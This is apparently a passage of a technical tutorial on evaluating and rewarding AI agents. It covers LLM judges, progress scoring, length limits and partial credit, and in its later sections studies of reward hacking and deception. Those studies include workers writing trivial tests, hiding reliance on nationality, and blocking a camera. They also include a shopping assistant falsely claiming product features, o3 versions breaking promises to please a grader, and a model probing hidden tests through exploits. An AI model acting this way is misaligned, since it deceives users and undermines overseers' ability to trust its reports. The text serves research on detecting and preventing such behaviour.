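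The team tested whether language models could do the same job. Their best judge, GPT-5.6-Sol at its highest reasoning setting, read each whole run in one request, sometimes with hundreds of screenshots. The table shows how well its answers agreed with the annotators', on a 100-point scale that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. The middle column shows how well a second person agreed with the annotators.

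| Question about the step | Second person | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it target? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step advance it? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does the step complete it? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge was nearly as good as people at recognising completed subgoals but much worse at recognising impossible ones. People called the targeted subgoal infeasible at 15.3 percent of steps, while the judge did so at 5.1 percent. Reasoning widened the gap, since the same model without it called the subgoal infeasible at 9.7 percent of steps. Wang and colleagues suspect that these questions are more subjective. An option may seem not to exist until someone opens the right submenu, and a code change that adds both a feature and a bug could count as progress or not.

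Completed subgoals measure current quality, while feasibility and progress help predict how the run will end. A judge with this pattern of errors is therefore fairly reliable about what an agent has done, but less reliable about whether the agent will finish. The published scores avoid part of this problem because people decided which subgoals were feasible, but an engineer with new tasks and no annotators would face all of it.

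The step labels also show inefficiency that final success doesn't reveal. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol completed every feasible subgoal on 76.4 and 74.8 percent of tasks, respectively. But Sonnet took 9.9 steps per completed subgoal, compared with 4.9 for Sol, and 39.8 steps per infeasible subgoal it tried, compared with 17.8. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed everything but at one point took 59 steps unrelated to the goal. For weaker agents, the labels can help locate the fault. Only 39.0 percent of Minimax M3's clicks advanced a subgoal, compared with 92.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, and in recorded runs Minimax M3 tried to close a window and missed the button.

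### Promise and progress

*AgentPRM* (by Xi and colleagues) is a trained model that scores each action by the chance of success after it, which the paper calls promise. It also learns progress, the change in that chance from one action to the next. There is only one score. Training penalises two kinds of error in it:

loss = ½ × (error in the score)² + β × (error in the change in score)²

Suppose the chance of success rises from 0.50 to 0.70. One model scores the two actions 0.60 and 0.80, and another scores them 0.60 and 0.60. Every score is wrong by 0.10, so the first term is the same for both models. But the first model gets the change exactly right, while the second predicts no change, which adds a penalty of 0.04 when β is 1, the value the team used.

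The team justifies the second term with the example of an agent that must leave a page to log in before it can post a comment. They say that scoring promise alone would undervalue this detour. The example seems to be a better argument against scoring how close the agent is to its goal than against scoring promise. An accurate forecast of success wouldn't fall when the agent opens the login page, because agents that log in are the ones that succeed.

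With a 3-billion-parameter worker and a beam search that kept eight attempts, *AgentPRM* solved 76.0 percent of simulated shopping tasks. A model that learned only promise, by giving every step its run's final result, solved 54.5 percent. On a crafting game the figures were 56.7 and 44.3 percent, and on a grid-world game the average rewards were almost equal. Removing the progress term lowered performance, but the two models also learned from different labels, so that term doesn't account for all of the gain.

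*AgentPRM* gets its labels by temporal-difference learning, which needs no replays. On the shopping tasks it scored 76.0 percent, against 70.5 percent for a version trained on rollouts, and it used about half as many tokens to make the labels. The rollout version was a weak baseline, however, because the team turned the rollouts into hard labels, which make poor forecasts.

Two limits matter for long runs. The test tasks allowed at most 6 or 20 rounds of interaction, and the method assumes that an action fully determines what happens next. Suppose the worker on attempt B runs its test, an action worth 0.70, and the test passes, raising the chance to 0.90. If the next action merely keeps it there, the method credits that action with 0.20 of progress, although the gain came from the test result. If the test fails, the method counts a drop of 0.30 against the next action. An engineer could avoid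 this by scoring the state after each response from the environment, before the agent acts again.

### What judges get wrong about whole runs

Many developers skip step scores and ask a language model whether the run succeeded. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested four general-purpose models this way on 292 web-agent runs, 32 percent of which experts considered successful. Depending on the model, 77 to 89 percent of the runs it labelled successful were real successes, but the models identified only 35 to 65 percent of all the real successes.

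Suppose a judge detects half of the successful runs, and 80 percent of the runs it labels successful really are. If agents succeed 32 percent of the time, the judge would report a success rate of 0.32 × 0.50 / 0.80, or 20 percent. Used as a training reward, it would give nothing to half of the successful runs. The judges received no screenshots and only part of the final page, which may explain some of the missed successes.

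A small model that outputs a probability without writing any text erred in the other direction. It identified 88.0 percent of the successful runs, but only 65.3 percent of the runs it marked as successful actually were. It ranked the runs about as well as two of the four larger judges, which means that much of the difference came from where each judge set its cutoff for success. An engineer can adjust that cutoff with a few hundred labelled runs. This is worth doing because misjudging even 10 to 15 percent of runs can substantially change which agent ranks first, according to *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026).

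Judges may also prefer longer runs, but there is less evidence for this than for their preference for longer answers. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) padded written answers with repeated sentences and asked a 7-billion-parameter judge to compare them with the originals. The judge chose the padded answer 7.5 percent of the time in English and 25 percent in Hindi, based on about 40 judgements in each language. KC also designed a version of the test for agents, which adds redundant steps to a run, but published no results from it.

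Such a preference would do real damage because long runs fail more often. *WorldBench* (2026), a multilingual test of nine models, found that success generally fell as runs got longer. A judge that marks down long runs will therefore look accurate. To prevent this, *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included long successes and short failures among its desktop runs. Long runs are also harder to judge. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of evaluator on choosing the better of two runs, and all three were much less accurate on long ones.

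A judge that reads only the request and the final reply has a more basic problem. In Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, the setting is a simulated support desk, where an agent should check that a customer is eligible before it issues a refund. If it skips the check and the customer happens to be eligible, its reply is the same as after a correct run. Mohammadi took correct runs, inserted one fault into each copy, and compared how often the judge objected to the two versions:

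paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

When a 14-billion-parameter judge saw only the replies, it flagged between 34 and 76 percent of the runs with four types of hidden fault. It flagged the originals exactly as often, so it did not distinguish the faulty runs from them at all. When the same model was shown every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

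Reading the steps did not make the judge check the reply, though. When the agent followed the procedure but added an invented promise to its reply, the judge caught one wording all eight times and the other three wordings once in 42. It also did worse on natural mistakes. A rule checker found faults in 13 of 60 runs by a real agent, all involving stopping too early, and the step-checking judge flagged only six.

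Some facts, such as whether a database now holds the right values, appear in neither the reply nor the record of steps. Shi and colleagues gave judges tools to check such facts directly. This raised the judges' average F1 by 0.13, to 0.72, where F1 combines how often a judge's success calls are right with what share of the actual successes it finds. That is a clear improvement, but the judges still make too many mistakes to decide rewards alone.

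### When the limit is not part of the task

Suppose attempt B stands at 0.70 when the program running it reaches its 40-step limit. The right score depends on why the limit was set.

If the engineer chose 40 steps only to keep training affordable, and the worker could carry on in real use, then B hasn't failed. The evaluator has merely stopped watching. In 2018 Pardo and colleagues proposed a rule for this case, called partial-episode bootstrapping. Where the work really ends, the evaluator learns from the outcome reward. Where only the training limit ends it, the evaluator uses its own estimate for the last state:

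- work ended: target = R
- limit reached: target = V(last state)

For B the target is 0.70, but programs that treat every stop as an ending use 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, one such stop lowers the estimate for B from 0.70 to 0.63, and ten lower it to 0.24, although nothing about the attempt has changed. The worker therefore learns to avoid approaches that take more than 40 steps, however good they are. Potential-based shaping needs the same correction. If B started with a potential of 0.20, its total reward at the limit should be 0.50, but setting the final potential to zero would make it −0.20.

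Some rules for combining step scores with outcomes contain this mistake in a less obvious form. *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains search agents with a step reward equal to the step's score plus the outcome reward minus 1. No step in a failed run can then earn positive credit, which is sensible if the answer is wrong. But if a run reaches the turn limit without an answer and counts as a failure, a step that scored 0.9 receives a reward of −0.1.

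Using the estimate can reward stalling if the estimate is too high. Suppose the evaluator gives 0.90 to a state from which the worker succeeds only 30 percent of the time. A worker that finishes from there scores 0.30 on average, but one that stalls until the limit scores 0.90. The engineer should let some randomly chosen runs continue past the limit and compare their results with the estimates. If the results are worse than the estimates, the worker may have learned to stall.

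### When the deadline is real

If the customer needs the repair by five o'clock and the work stops at five, there is no later result to forecast, so the right score is the value if stopped now. For B, that is 0, or 0.10 if the customer pays for each requirement met.

A forecast is still useful before the deadline, but it has to account for the remaining time. B might be worth 0.70 with 60 steps left and almost nothing with five, even though its files are identical. An evaluator without access to the remaining time will average these cases and be wrong about both. Pardo and colleagues recommended including the remaining time in the state for this reason.

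Whether hitting a token limit in training should count as a failure depends on the limit the model will have in use. A model that will have 8,000 tokens to answer in use has failed if it runs out at 8,000 in training. If it will have 64,000, running out at 8,000 is weak evidence of whether it would have succeeded.

### Reasoning cut off by a length limit

Developers of reasoning models face this choice constantly because training programs cap the length of each response. Early in training in *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of responses hit the cap. These responses could not reliably earn a reward even if their partial reasoning was useful, and over time the worker model adapted by writing shorter responses.

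Take ten responses to one problem. Four finish, and three of those are correct. The other six hit the cap, and one of them would have been correct with more room. The estimated success rate depends on how the program treats those six:

| Treatment of the six responses | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 30% |
| Leave them out | 75% |
| Count each at its estimated value, one sixth | 40% |

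The right figure is 40 percent if the cap is artificial and 30 percent if it is real. Leaving out the unfinished responses gives the right figure only if they would have done as well as the finished ones.

Leaving out responses that hit the length cap, called masking, is nevertheless common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes it as part of DAPO, a method for training reasoning models. The argument for masking is that a penalty would also fall on correct reasoning that came before the cap. The drawback is that rambling goes unpunished. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), which trained coding models, more masking made responses grow faster towards the cap and become less varied, and performance rose quickly, then fell. Masking only the capped responses that were not incorrect and did not repeat themselves was more stable and ended with better performance than masking all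 of them or none.

A softer method lowers the reward as a response approaches the cap:

reward − λ × (length − safe length) / (maximum length − safe length)

The penalty applies only above the safe length. With a safe length of 8,000 tokens, a maximum of 10,000 and λ = 0.5, a correct answer of 9,000 tokens earns 0.75. This makes the penalty for length explicit, but the score is no longer a forecast of correctness.

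Other developers make the limit part of the task because they want shorter reasoning. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives a reward of 1 to a correct response within a set length and 0 to everything else. This rule is right for a model that must be brief, but on a hard problem that needs a longer response, it gives every response the same score of 0. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) avoids this by acting only on problems where every sampled response was correct. It cuts unusually long responses short and grades what remains, so a response loses its reward if a part it needed was cut.

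A worker may also face a limit that varies. One user waits a minute and another an hour. The budget-relative method from the first section, which grades the worker's best answer at several points in its reasoning, suits this case. If P(b) is the chance that the limit will be b, the expected reward is:

score = sum over budgets of P(b) × reward for the answer available at b

Suppose budgets of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens are equally likely. A chain of reasoning that has the right answer from 4,000 tokens onward scores 0.67, while one that has it only at 8,000 scores 0.33. If every user allowed 8,000 tokens, both would be worth 1, and it would be a mistake to prefer the faster chain. The weights therefore need to match the budgets users actually set. Too much weight on small budgets would teach a worker to guess early and skip the investigation that makes attempt B promising.

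### Partial credit

Evaluators often grade an interrupted run by giving credit for the finished parts. *OSWorld-Pro* uses the percentage of subgoals completed when it compares judges with people on whole tasks. One of its tasks, a quarterly business review, has 13 subgoals: three for a spreadsheet, four for a written report and six for a presentation. An agent that stops after finishing the spreadsheet and the report has completed 7 of 13, or 54 percent.

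That figure depends on how finely someone divided the work. The presentation's title page, agenda, financial overview, recommendations and extra slide are five separate subgoals. If they counted as one subgoal, the same run would score 7 of 9, or 78 percent.

Easy subgoals inflate the score in a similar way. An agent could complete six subgoals, or 46 percent, by entering some figures in a spreadsheet, typing a few paragraphs and making four plain slides, without a formula, a chart or a table of contents. *OSWorld-Pro* selects tasks whose subgoals depend on one another, which should limit the inflation, but an agent can still make an agenda slide without styling the report's headings. Weighting subgoals by how long they take a skilled person would help.

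It wouldn't help with attempt A. A meets six requirements, some of which may have taken real effort, but its design probably can't meet the other four. Partial credit still gives it 0.60, far more than B. That grade is fair if the customer will accept and pay for six working features. But the score is a bad reason to continue A, and an even worse reason to train the worker to produce more attempts like it.

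Partial credit can also change which agent looks best. These are results for four of the models on the full benchmark, in percent:

| Model | Feasible subgoals completed | Tasks with all feasible subgoals completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 93.2 | 74.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 93.1 | 74.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.7 | 77.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6 | 75.7 |

Claude Opus 4.8 finished the most tasks of any model tested but ranked sixth by subgoals, apparently because it left more undone when it failed. The comparison may warrant caution because GPT-5.6-Sol graded every run, including its own. The team was reassured that Sol ranked four other models above itself on finished tasks, but the three GPT-5.6 models took the top three places by subgoals.

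Another gap in the rule is that it counts a subgoal as completed if any step completed it, so an agent that builds the spreadsheet and later deletes it could keep the credit. *WorldBench* describes a stricter standard that requires a run to reach a "valid and preserved final state". When a run is interrupted, the evaluator should likewise check each subgoal against what exists at that point.

### Side effects

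An agent can also complete every subgoal but damage something else. Judges are poor at noticing this. In Subramanian's test, the four general-purpose judges had F1 scores of only 27 to 34 percent for detecting unintended side effects, although these figures are rough because there were 19 cases. The same judges scored 84 to 90 percent for detecting needless repetition. Where possible, using a program to list every file, record and message that changed during the run is safer, with a flag on any that the agent had no reason to change for the task.

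Permanent harm should count in full whenever the run stops. Suppose the worker on attempt B has destroyed some customer records, at a cost equal to 0.30 of a successful repair, and then reaches an artificial limit. If V(s) forecasts only whether the repair will work, B should score 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. The limit is a reason to estimate the unseen result, but the harm has already happened. (If the forecast already includes the lost records, subtracting them again would count them twice.)

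A harmful but temporary change should lower the expected final value less than the value if stopped now. Suppose the worker switches off a login check while it tests the repair, and forgets to switch it back on in 5 percent of such runs. If leaving the check off would do as much harm as a successful repair does good, the expected final value should fall by 0.05. The value if stopped now should fall by 1, because the check would stay off if the run ended at that moment.

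Adding harm and partial credit into one total lets completed work offset harm. If each of 13 subgoals earns 1/13 and deleting an unrelated file deducts 0.10, completing two extra subgoals more than makes up for the deletion. A serious harm should therefore fail the run outright, or at least appear as a separate score that completed work cannot offset. The skipped eligibility check belongs in that separate score too. This customer was entitled to the refund, so nobody lost money, but an agent that skips the check will eventually give a refund to someone who isn't entitled to it.

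## When the worker learns to influence the score

Checking an evaluator against finished work assumes that the final result is measured correctly. If the worker can influence that measurement, an accurate forecast can make things worse. Suppose the worker on attempt B has to write the tests that will decide whether its repair passes. With thorough tests, the repair passes 70 percent of the time. With ten trivial tests, it passes 95 percent of the time but works only 30 percent of the time.

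An evaluator trained on finished runs will learn to give the state with trivial tests a score of 0.95. That forecast is perfectly calibrated and passes the no-drift test, because both checks use the same corrupted result. If training rewards progress, writing trivial tests earns 0.25 more than writing thorough ones. The worker would also learn to write trivial tests under an outcome reward, though more slowly, and potential-based shaping wouldn't change that.

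The best remedy is a measurement the worker can't manipulate, such as hidden tests. The problem is harder when the engineer has no such measurement or can't be sure it is safe from manipulation.

### Training on one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking. In the single-step kind, one undesired action earns a high reward. The multi-step kind takes at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone, such as writing trivial tests and then writing code that passes only those tests.

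Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, is meant to prevent multi-step hacks even when nobody can recognise them. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and training works like this:

1. The worker takes one step.
2. An overseer looks at the state and the step, and predicts how much the step will help with the rest of the task. This prediction is the foresight approval.
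3. The step's reward is the approval plus any reward the task gives immediately.
4. The training program treats the step as if it were a complete task, so no later reward can count towards it.

The worker then takes its next step, and the program trains on that one separately. The two methods therefore maximise different quantities when the worker takes action a in state s:

ordinary training: r(s, a) + E[sum of later rewards]

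MONA: r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

In the example, suppose the overseer checks only whether each test is valid, and so gives both sets of tests an approval of 0.60.

| Tests | Approval | Expected later reward | Credit in ordinary training | Credit in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 0.60 |
| Trivial | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.55 | 0.60 |

MONA removes the advantage of trivial tests even though the overseer has not noticed anything wrong with them, so the worker has no reason to start writing them. It also has no reason to prefer thorough tests unless the overseer gives them higher approval.

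Foresight approval must not depend on what the action led to. This rules out rollout labels such as those in *Math-Shepherd*, an example Farquhar and colleagues give. Within that limit, the overseer can put in as much effort as the decision deserves, even a whole research project. The worker can explain why its step is a good idea, though this gives it more opportunity to persuade the overseer of something false.

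The idea goes back to approval-directed agents, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer, after thinking at length, would rate each possible action, and takes the action with the highest estimate. In chess, it would play the moves its overseer considers good, which may not be the moves that win. Christiano accepted this limit because he expected mistakes in this design to do less damage. An apathetic overseer would probably produce a lazy agent, whereas an agent with the wrong goal might work against its user.

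Farquhar and colleagues also use a diagram of what each action can affect to prove which "control incentives" a worker has. A worker has a control incentive over something if it could get more reward by controlling it. Ordinary training gives the worker this incentive over every later state and reward, while MONA limits it to the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. So MONA does not stop the worker from trying to mislead the overseer about the present step.

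### Tests, loans and a camera

The first of their three experiments closely resembles the example above. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests, and then wrote code. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was mainly the share of the worker's own tests that it passed. The team trained ten workers with each method, using the same rewards. The methods differed only in whether the reward for the code could count towards the tests.

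After about 500 training steps, the ordinary workers typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, one worker wrote code that returned the list unchanged and tested it only on a list that was already in order. It earned a high reward, but the code would fail on almost any other list. The MONA workers earned less reward but did better on hidden tests, and on the same problem the MONA worker's code sorted the list.

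Gemini was already good at such problems, so the team told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They believe this artificial handicap affected what the workers explored during training.

In the second experiment, the worker summarised a loan application, then used only the summary to accept or reject it. A monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality in the summary. The team built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70 percent of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a worker that ignored nationality could average at most 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40.

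The ordinary workers exceeded 0.40, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. To find out why, the team changed only the nationality in each application and kept the same answer as correct. The ordinary workers then did much worse, so nationality must have been affecting their decisions. The MONA workers stayed close to 0.40 and did equally well after the change.

The penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, rewarding the worker for mentioning nationality, and got much the same result. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. Removing a penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that a worker will reason openly.

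The third experiment used a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The worker got a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole, and the task ended when the camera detected a box going in. The team wanted the worker to push in one box. But the worker could use a box to block the camera's view, and then push both boxes into the hole for twice the reward.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the data released with the original experiment. Under ordinary training, in 91.5 percent of attempts the worker blocked the camera and scored twice, and in 7.7 percent it did what the team intended. Under MONA, these rates were 0.0 and 99.9 percent.

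These results are very good, but the approval came from a policy that the team had computed to behave exactly as intended, and a real project would have nothing like it. In a further test, training started from a worker that always blocked the camera, and MONA taught it to stop. This showed that MONA changes what the worker is rewarded for and doesn't merely steer it away from discovering the trick.

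The team also tried settings between the two methods, in which rewards from the next few steps counted. Camera-blocking became more common as more steps counted. When the team added random errors to the approval, the worker needed more steps of real reward to do the task well. Even with large errors, the worker still did well without blocking the camera at one setting, but an engineer would have to find that setting without being able to see the hacking.

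### When approval depends on results

An engineer might try to improve the approval by having a separate, frozen model finish the task and basing it on the result. The frozen model never learns, so the worker can't coordinate with its own later steps. When Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task, with MONA's one-step training otherwise unchanged, the reward hacking returned. The worker learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use nationality.

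The way credit was assigned explains the result. A summary that led to a more profitable decision earned higher approval, no matter who made the decision. The overseer no longer had to understand or endorse the reason.

Approval can depend on results to different degrees. The team lists six ways to produce it, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| Source of the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
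| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Rewards only plans the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be to the worker | Rewards only steps whose value the overseer can see |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | The predictor may foresee a successful hack and rate it highly |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in reality | The worker may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
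| The worker finishes the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator earns credit |
| The worker finishes the task in reality | Equivalent to ordinary training |

The second row describes the approval in the test-writing and loan experiments. The order as a whole is based on argument, and nobody has yet measured it in a realistic setting. The third row is the most surprising, because a prediction market might be more accurate than the overseer. But traders who expected a hack to succeed would bid up its price without telling the overseer why, so predicting the corrupted result more accurately would make the reward worse.

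An engineer can still check how good the overseer is by comparing its approvals with the results of hidden tests. But retraining the overseer to predict results that the worker can influence is dangerous, because those results then become part of the reward again.

### What the worker can no longer learn

MONA leaves single-step hacks in place. In the programming task, the worker could read its ten tests and write code that simply lists the ten expected answers. It needs no preparation in the first step to do this. (The reward included a small penalty for long code, which made this trick less attractive.)

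MONA's protection therefore depends on how much counts as one step. If a step covers twenty edits, a coding agent can write trivial tests and code to match within that step, and MONA won't prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues advise making a step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. The engineer should also set the step boundaries, because workers that controlled the boundaries themselves learned to split or merge steps for extra reward.

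The method also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, that experts thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated it poorly. Go has a reliable final score, so training on outcomes was the right choice. When the score is unreliable, an engineer can't easily tell an unexpectedly good strategy from a successful hack, and MONA discourages both.

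The worker can still become better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value an expert would achieve after each action, the best MONA policy does at least as well as that expert. It can do better because it chooses the best action at every step, which the expert may not do. If the approval equals the value under the best possible policy, MONA finds a best policy too. Both proofs assume exact values, and the obvious way to get those is to let the expert finish the work many times, which would make the approval depend on results again.

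MONA also does not rule out multi-step hacks. A step that sets up a hack may look like the best step to the overseer, so the worker may take it by accident. Or the worker may have picked up goals of its own and plan ahead for them, even though training never rewarded such planning. The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a similar objection to short-sighted training in 2020.

Heath's March 2026 extension of the camera experiment replaced the near-perfect approval with a learned one. One simple model predicted the chance that a step belonged to the intended behaviour, another predicted the chance that it belonged to the hack, and the approval was the first minus the second. In the best run, the worker never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent with perfect approval.

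This is weak evidence about learned overseers in either direction. The run had 1,536 training steps, while the original runs had about a million, and most settings had only one run. A worker that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack, so this one may have shown no hacking only because it had not learned enough. Longer training could bring back the intended behaviour, the hacking, or both.

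### Judging after simulated consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, make nearly the opposite proposal. They worry that the worker can also influence the overseer's predictions. A shopping assistant that exaggerates a product's strengths will get a high rating from a customer who hasn't received the product yet. Training on such ratings rewards the assistant for creating false hopes. Similarly, in the experiment described earlier, human evaluators approved more wrong programs after the worker was trained.

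Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, delays the rating. The assistant gives its advice, a simulated customer decides what to buy, and a language model simulates what happens next. Only then does an evaluator rate the assistant. The paper expresses the difference as two expected values:

foresight value = expected benefit, given what the customer believes after the conversation

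hindsight value = expected benefit, given what the simulator predicts about the world

The assistant's words can change what the customer believes and therefore buys, but they should not change the simulator's prediction of what a given purchase will lead to. Even if that prediction is wrong, the assistant gains nothing by making it more wrong, provided the simulator doesn't use the assistant's claims as evidence.

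To test this, Liang and colleagues built an online shop. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chose among three products whose features only the assistant could see. The customer's true benefit was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,500 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,200 would get 0.80.

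A 70-billion-parameter model served as the customer, the simulator and the evaluator. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter assistant, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| When the evaluator gave feedback in training | Rating | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulation by the 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After a simulation by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

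Training on immediate feedback produced almost perfect ratings but terrible advice. In one example, the assistant trained this way told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when none did, while the assistant trained with hindsight told the truth. Even the small model's less accurate simulations were enough to make the average benefit positive.

The team then tested two assistants with 200 people. Both were trained on simulated feedback, one on immediate feedback and the other with hindsight. At the end of the conversation, participants rated them almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. When buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the first assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The average true benefit was −0.16 with the first and 0.43 with the second, and buyers regretted 64 percent of purchases with the first and 23 percent with the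 second. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can miss a large difference in quality, at least when customers can't check the facts themselves.

How far into the future the simulation must look depends on how late the consequences arrive. With a discount factor of γ, stopping after N steps changes the comparison between two policies by at most:

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

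With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is 10. The error is at most 1.09 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. These bounds cover only the error from stopping early, not errors from consequences that the simulator gets wrong or that look better to the evaluator than they are.

### Which errors each removes

Farquhar and colleagues reply that the shopping assistant's exaggeration is a single-step hack. They say hindsight can address such hacks but makes multi-step hacks possible again, and they point to the loan task, where using a frozen model's result as the approval brought the hacking back. For future systems much more capable than people, they think it is safer to use foresight approval and to deal with single-step hacks by giving overseers better tools for judging each step.

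The two sets of results are compatible. In the shop, the consequence was whether a product had the required feature, and nothing the assistant said could change that. In the loan task, the final reward favoured decisions based on nationality, which the designers wanted to avoid. The loan experiment also wasn't a direct test of hindsight feedback, because a program scored the final decision and no evaluator reviewed it. An evaluator might have objected, but only if they could see that nationality had affected the decision, rather than just the profit it made.

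| What the worker does | Foresight approval | Feedback after simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerates what a step will achieve | Rewards it if the overseer believes the claim | Removes the reward if the simulation exposes the claim |
| Prepares a false result at a later step | Gives no credit for the later result | Rewards it if the false result convinces the evaluator |
| Takes a good step that nobody understands | Gives it little reward | Rewards it if the simulation shows the benefit |

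Suppose the worker on attempt C tells the overseer that its rewrite will handle every case. If this raises the overseer's forecast from 0.75 to 0.95 without changing the code, foresight approval adds 0.20 to the worker's score for the claim. Scoring by a simulation that finishes the rewrite and tests it properly would add nothing. But if the worker instead writes trivial tests for that simulation to run, foresight approval becomes the more reliable method. The engineer therefore has to judge whether the overseer's prediction or the evidence about what happened is easier to corrupt.

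### Workers that follow the grader

So far, the worker has learned particular tricks because they earned reward. It may also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that, even when its users or developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking worker and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

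Their method, a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, is to change what a model believes about its grader. They train two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and the users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. The documents describe only what each side prefers, so the model can't simply copy an example of how AI systems respond. The basic measure is:

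gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader prefers it − rate when the other side prefers it

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. For most comparisons, the team converts the rates to log-odds because a rate already near 0 or 100 percent has little room to move.

Both preferences have to appear in the documents. In early trials that described only one side, models often inferred that the other side wanted the same thing, so a change in behaviour didn't show which side they were following. Stating the preferences in the prompt would also be unreliable, since some models recognise such a prompt as a test. One model's explanation was that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

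The team applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. With the preferences swapped, it broke the promise 9 percent of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two versions.

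The size of that increase deserves some caution because both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often than before, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty in general. But the trend also appeared in the average of 14 coding tests about harmless style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while preferences between the other parties changed little. The strength of the trend varied between tests.

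Training a model to cheat had a larger effect. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and 86 points in a version that had learned to reward-hack.

Foresight approval would not necessarily prevent this. The overseer who approves each step is also a grader, and MONA leaves the worker with an incentive to influence that approval. It does remove the reward for preparing later results, which matters more if workers are already looking for ways to do so. In early 2025, Farquhar's team considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. Højmark and colleagues have since described an evaluation by the research group METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. METR did catch the model cheating, but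 the model's early steps were an attempt to get at tests that were supposed to be out of its reach.
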